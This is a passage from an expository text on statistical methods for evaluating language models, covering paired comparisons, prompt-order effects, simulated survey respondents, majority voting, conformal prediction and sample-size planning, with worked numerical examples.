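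Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because differences in difficulty partly cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. Paired comparisons also benefit more from sampling several answers per question. Suppose each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. The difference between their scores on a question then has a variance of 0.350, of which 0.017 comes from the choice of question and 0.333 from random draws. Averaging ten answers per question from each model reduces this variance to 0.050, a factor of seven, compared with a factor of 2.5 for a single model's score.

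Many benchmarks put the same worked examples before every question. If the examples are always in the same order, its effect is shared by all the questions, so adding more questions doesn't average it out. Suppose the order shifts overall accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a benchmark of 10,000 independent questions, the choice of questions contributes at most 0.5 points to the standard error, but the 2 points from order remain. Using a new random order for each question lets most of the order effect average out.

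A regression model can separate these sources of variation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each of 22 language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report that NIST announced. In one example, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They answered individual table questions more consistently, so repeating the logic questions would be more informative. The regression often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

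### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use a model in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the survey question, and record the reply as that person's answer. Let μ be the average that the model would give over unlimited calls, θ the average in the human population, and σ² the variance of a single answer. With M independent answers, Hou and Wang give the expected squared error as

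σ²/M + (μ − θ)²

Only the first term gets smaller as M grows. Suppose 45% of people would say yes and the model says yes 50% of the time. A 95% interval from 100 model answers contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions. An interval from 1,000 answers contains it in only 10.9%, because the interval is narrower but still centered near 50%.

Real errors can be larger than 5 points. Hou and Wang cite a study that had a model answer three recent questionnaires from the American Trends Panel, a large US survey. Across nearly 300 questions, the model's shares were off by an average of about 12 percentage points. A random sample of 11 people has about the same average error on a question that splits the public evenly.

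An accurate overall average can also hide errors for individual groups. If 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large group agree with a statement, a model that gives 50% for both gets the total right but misses the 40-point difference between them. Two errors can also offset each other. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the true share is 50% and the simulated sample gives 52%, but only because the sample has too many members of the group that agrees less. Correcting the mix of groups moves the estimate to 60%.

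Simulated answers also tend to vary less than people's, which makes standard errors calculated from them too small. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) reviews studies that found this reduced variation. Madden recommends using each personal description for only one simulated respondent and keeping earlier simulated answers out of the prompt. Both steps reduce dependence among the answers, but neither makes the model resemble the population. Madden also points to a method that compares simulated answers with human ones and limits how many simulated answers can be counted when calculating a confidence interval.

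Lin (2026), *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the usual term, pseudoreplication, for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. A researcher who collects 1,000 answers from each of three models has a sample of three for drawing conclusions about language models in general. Lin recommends that studies with fewer than about five models only describe the models they tested.

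In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) argues that a model's answers can replace human data, provided that the analysis needs only the average response in each condition of an experiment and the model's training data are independent draws that represent the target population. Yang proves that, under these assumptions, the squared error of the model's average approaches the square of a fixed bias as the training data grow. The bias is zero if the model is flexible enough to represent how people respond.

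The text used to train language models is not a random sample of anyone's survey answers, so a researcher can't assume the bias is small. Yang therefore requires at least 500 pairs of human and model answers to measure the bias, with at least 50 for each condition. The researcher should abandon the model if the bias is as large as the effect of interest, if the model's answers are more than ten times as variable as people's, or if more than 5% of prompts don't clearly convey the intended condition.

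These checks are sensible but expensive. In one of Yang's hypothetical examples, model answers replace a political survey that would need 200 people, 100 in each of two conditions. The protocol needs 500 human answers for calibration and another 200 for a final check. This can save money only if one calibration serves several later studies, and the researcher would have to show that the bias stays the same from one study to the next.

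Another approach keeps the human sample and uses the model to make it more precise. Suppose 100 randomly chosen people answer a question, and the researcher has profiles of another 900 people from the same population. The model predicts an answer for all 1,000. The estimate is

λ × (average prediction for the 900) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) for the 100

where λ is a weight chosen in advance. If the predictions are too high by a constant amount, the error enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, but better predictions make it more precise.

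In Hou and Wang's worked example, the best λ is 0.90 and the estimate is as precise as a survey of 148 people, so the 900 predictions add as much precision as 48 more respondents would. Asking the model again about the same 900 profiles would not enlarge the sample of people. In a real study of diet, the method increased the effective sample size by about 14% with a tuned λ, but with λ fixed at 1 it made the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone.

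Few studies have tested whether intervals based on simulated answers contain the true value as often as they should. Hou and Wang found only two among the 27 studies they compared in detail.

### Majority votes

A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. The vote uses only the counts, which loses no information if the answers are exchangeable. But exchangeability doesn't ensure that voting helps.

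The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Separate calls to a model are independent once the question is fixed, but the probability of a correct answer differs between questions. Suppose it is 0.8 on two thirds of the questions and 0.2 on the rest. The average is still 0.6, but a majority of 11 is right only 66% of the time, and more votes cannot raise this above 67%.

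Across questions, the votes are exchangeable but not independent, because if one answer to a question is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. When the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. Lin cites evidence that language models failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses beats most individual guesses, because the models' errors were not independent.

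Using a different order for each vote reduces only the mistakes that depend on order. Votes from different models can have different errors, but models trained on similar text are likely to share many of them. Votes taken within one conversation may carry even less information, because the model can copy its first answer, and ten copies of an answer are no more informative than one.

### Conformal prediction

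Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, a simple version works as follows:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a threshold.
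4. For a new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the threshold.

If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. For n calibration questions and a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

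This argument requires the questions to be exchangeable, but it doesn't limit how much the model's predictions can depend on order. An order-sensitive model may produce larger sets, but the guarantee holds if the user prepares every prompt in the same way. If the calibration prompts list the options in random order and later prompts list them alphabetically, the scores may no longer be comparable.

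The guarantee also fails when later questions differ from the calibration questions. Suppose 20% of the later questions come from a new subject in which the sets contain the correct answer only half the time. If coverage remains 90% on the others, overall coverage falls to 82%.

Even without such a change, the 90% is an average over questions. Hou and Wang illustrate this with intervals that cover the truth 99% of the time on nine tenths of tasks and 59% of the time on the rest. Average coverage is 95%, but someone whose tasks are all of the second kind would get only 59%. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the coverage that a particular threshold achieves has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

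The 99 calibration questions and the new question are also not exchangeable if the 99 come from ten passages and the new one comes from an eleventh, because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Taking one question from each of 99 passages would avoid this problem. Calling the model 100 times for each calibration question would make the scores more precise, but there would still be only 99 questions.

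### How many answers to collect

The number of answers needed depends on the study. Żatuchin's protocol for brand recommendations originally gave fixed numbers of runs, but the corrected version withdraws them. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company whose product uses the protocol, now recommends a pilot study instead. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the prompts' averages that comes from real differences between prompts. With five runs per prompt, reliability was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52) for five versions of one question about gifts. A few runs can therefore be enough to tell very different prompts apart but far too few to compare similar ones. In Żatuchin's simulations of a large difference between two prompts, five runs of each detected the difference less than a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took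 15 to 25 runs of each.

A study of a model's answers can proceed as follows:

1. **Name the target.** Decide whether the result should describe one prompt, a range of wordings or orders, a population of questions, or people. For people, plan to collect human answers as well.
2. **Randomise the order.** Draw a new task-preserving order for each question and, where possible, each call.
3. **Include a same-order control.** Repeat several of the shuffled prompts unchanged.
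4. **Use separate calls.** Turn off memory and any storage of complete answers. When comparing prompts, mix their calls in random sequence.
5. **Keep a record.** Log every call with its time, model version and settings, and repeat some calls on other days.
6. **Analyse by group.** Average the answers within each order, question or passage, whichever is the largest unit that the study sampled independently, and calculate the standard error from those averages. Report the number of groups and the correlation within them. With fewer than about 20 groups, Lin advises using corrected methods, because ordinary clustered standard errors may be too small.

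Suppose the company in the headache trial wants to estimate the model's average rate of yes answers over all orders of the records, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. It runs a pilot with 20 random orders and five answers for each. The repeated answers also serve as a same-order control for all 20 orders. The variance of the averages for the 20 orders is 0.06, and the variance of single answers within an order is 0.20. Random draws account for 0.20/5 = 0.04 of the variance of the averages, so A is about 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and r is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09.

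With one answer per order, the company needs (0.02 + 0.20)/0.02² = 550 orders and 550 calls. With five answers per order, it needs 150 orders and 750 calls. With only the pilot's 20 orders, the standard error could not fall below √(0.02/20), or about 3.2 points, however many calls the company made.
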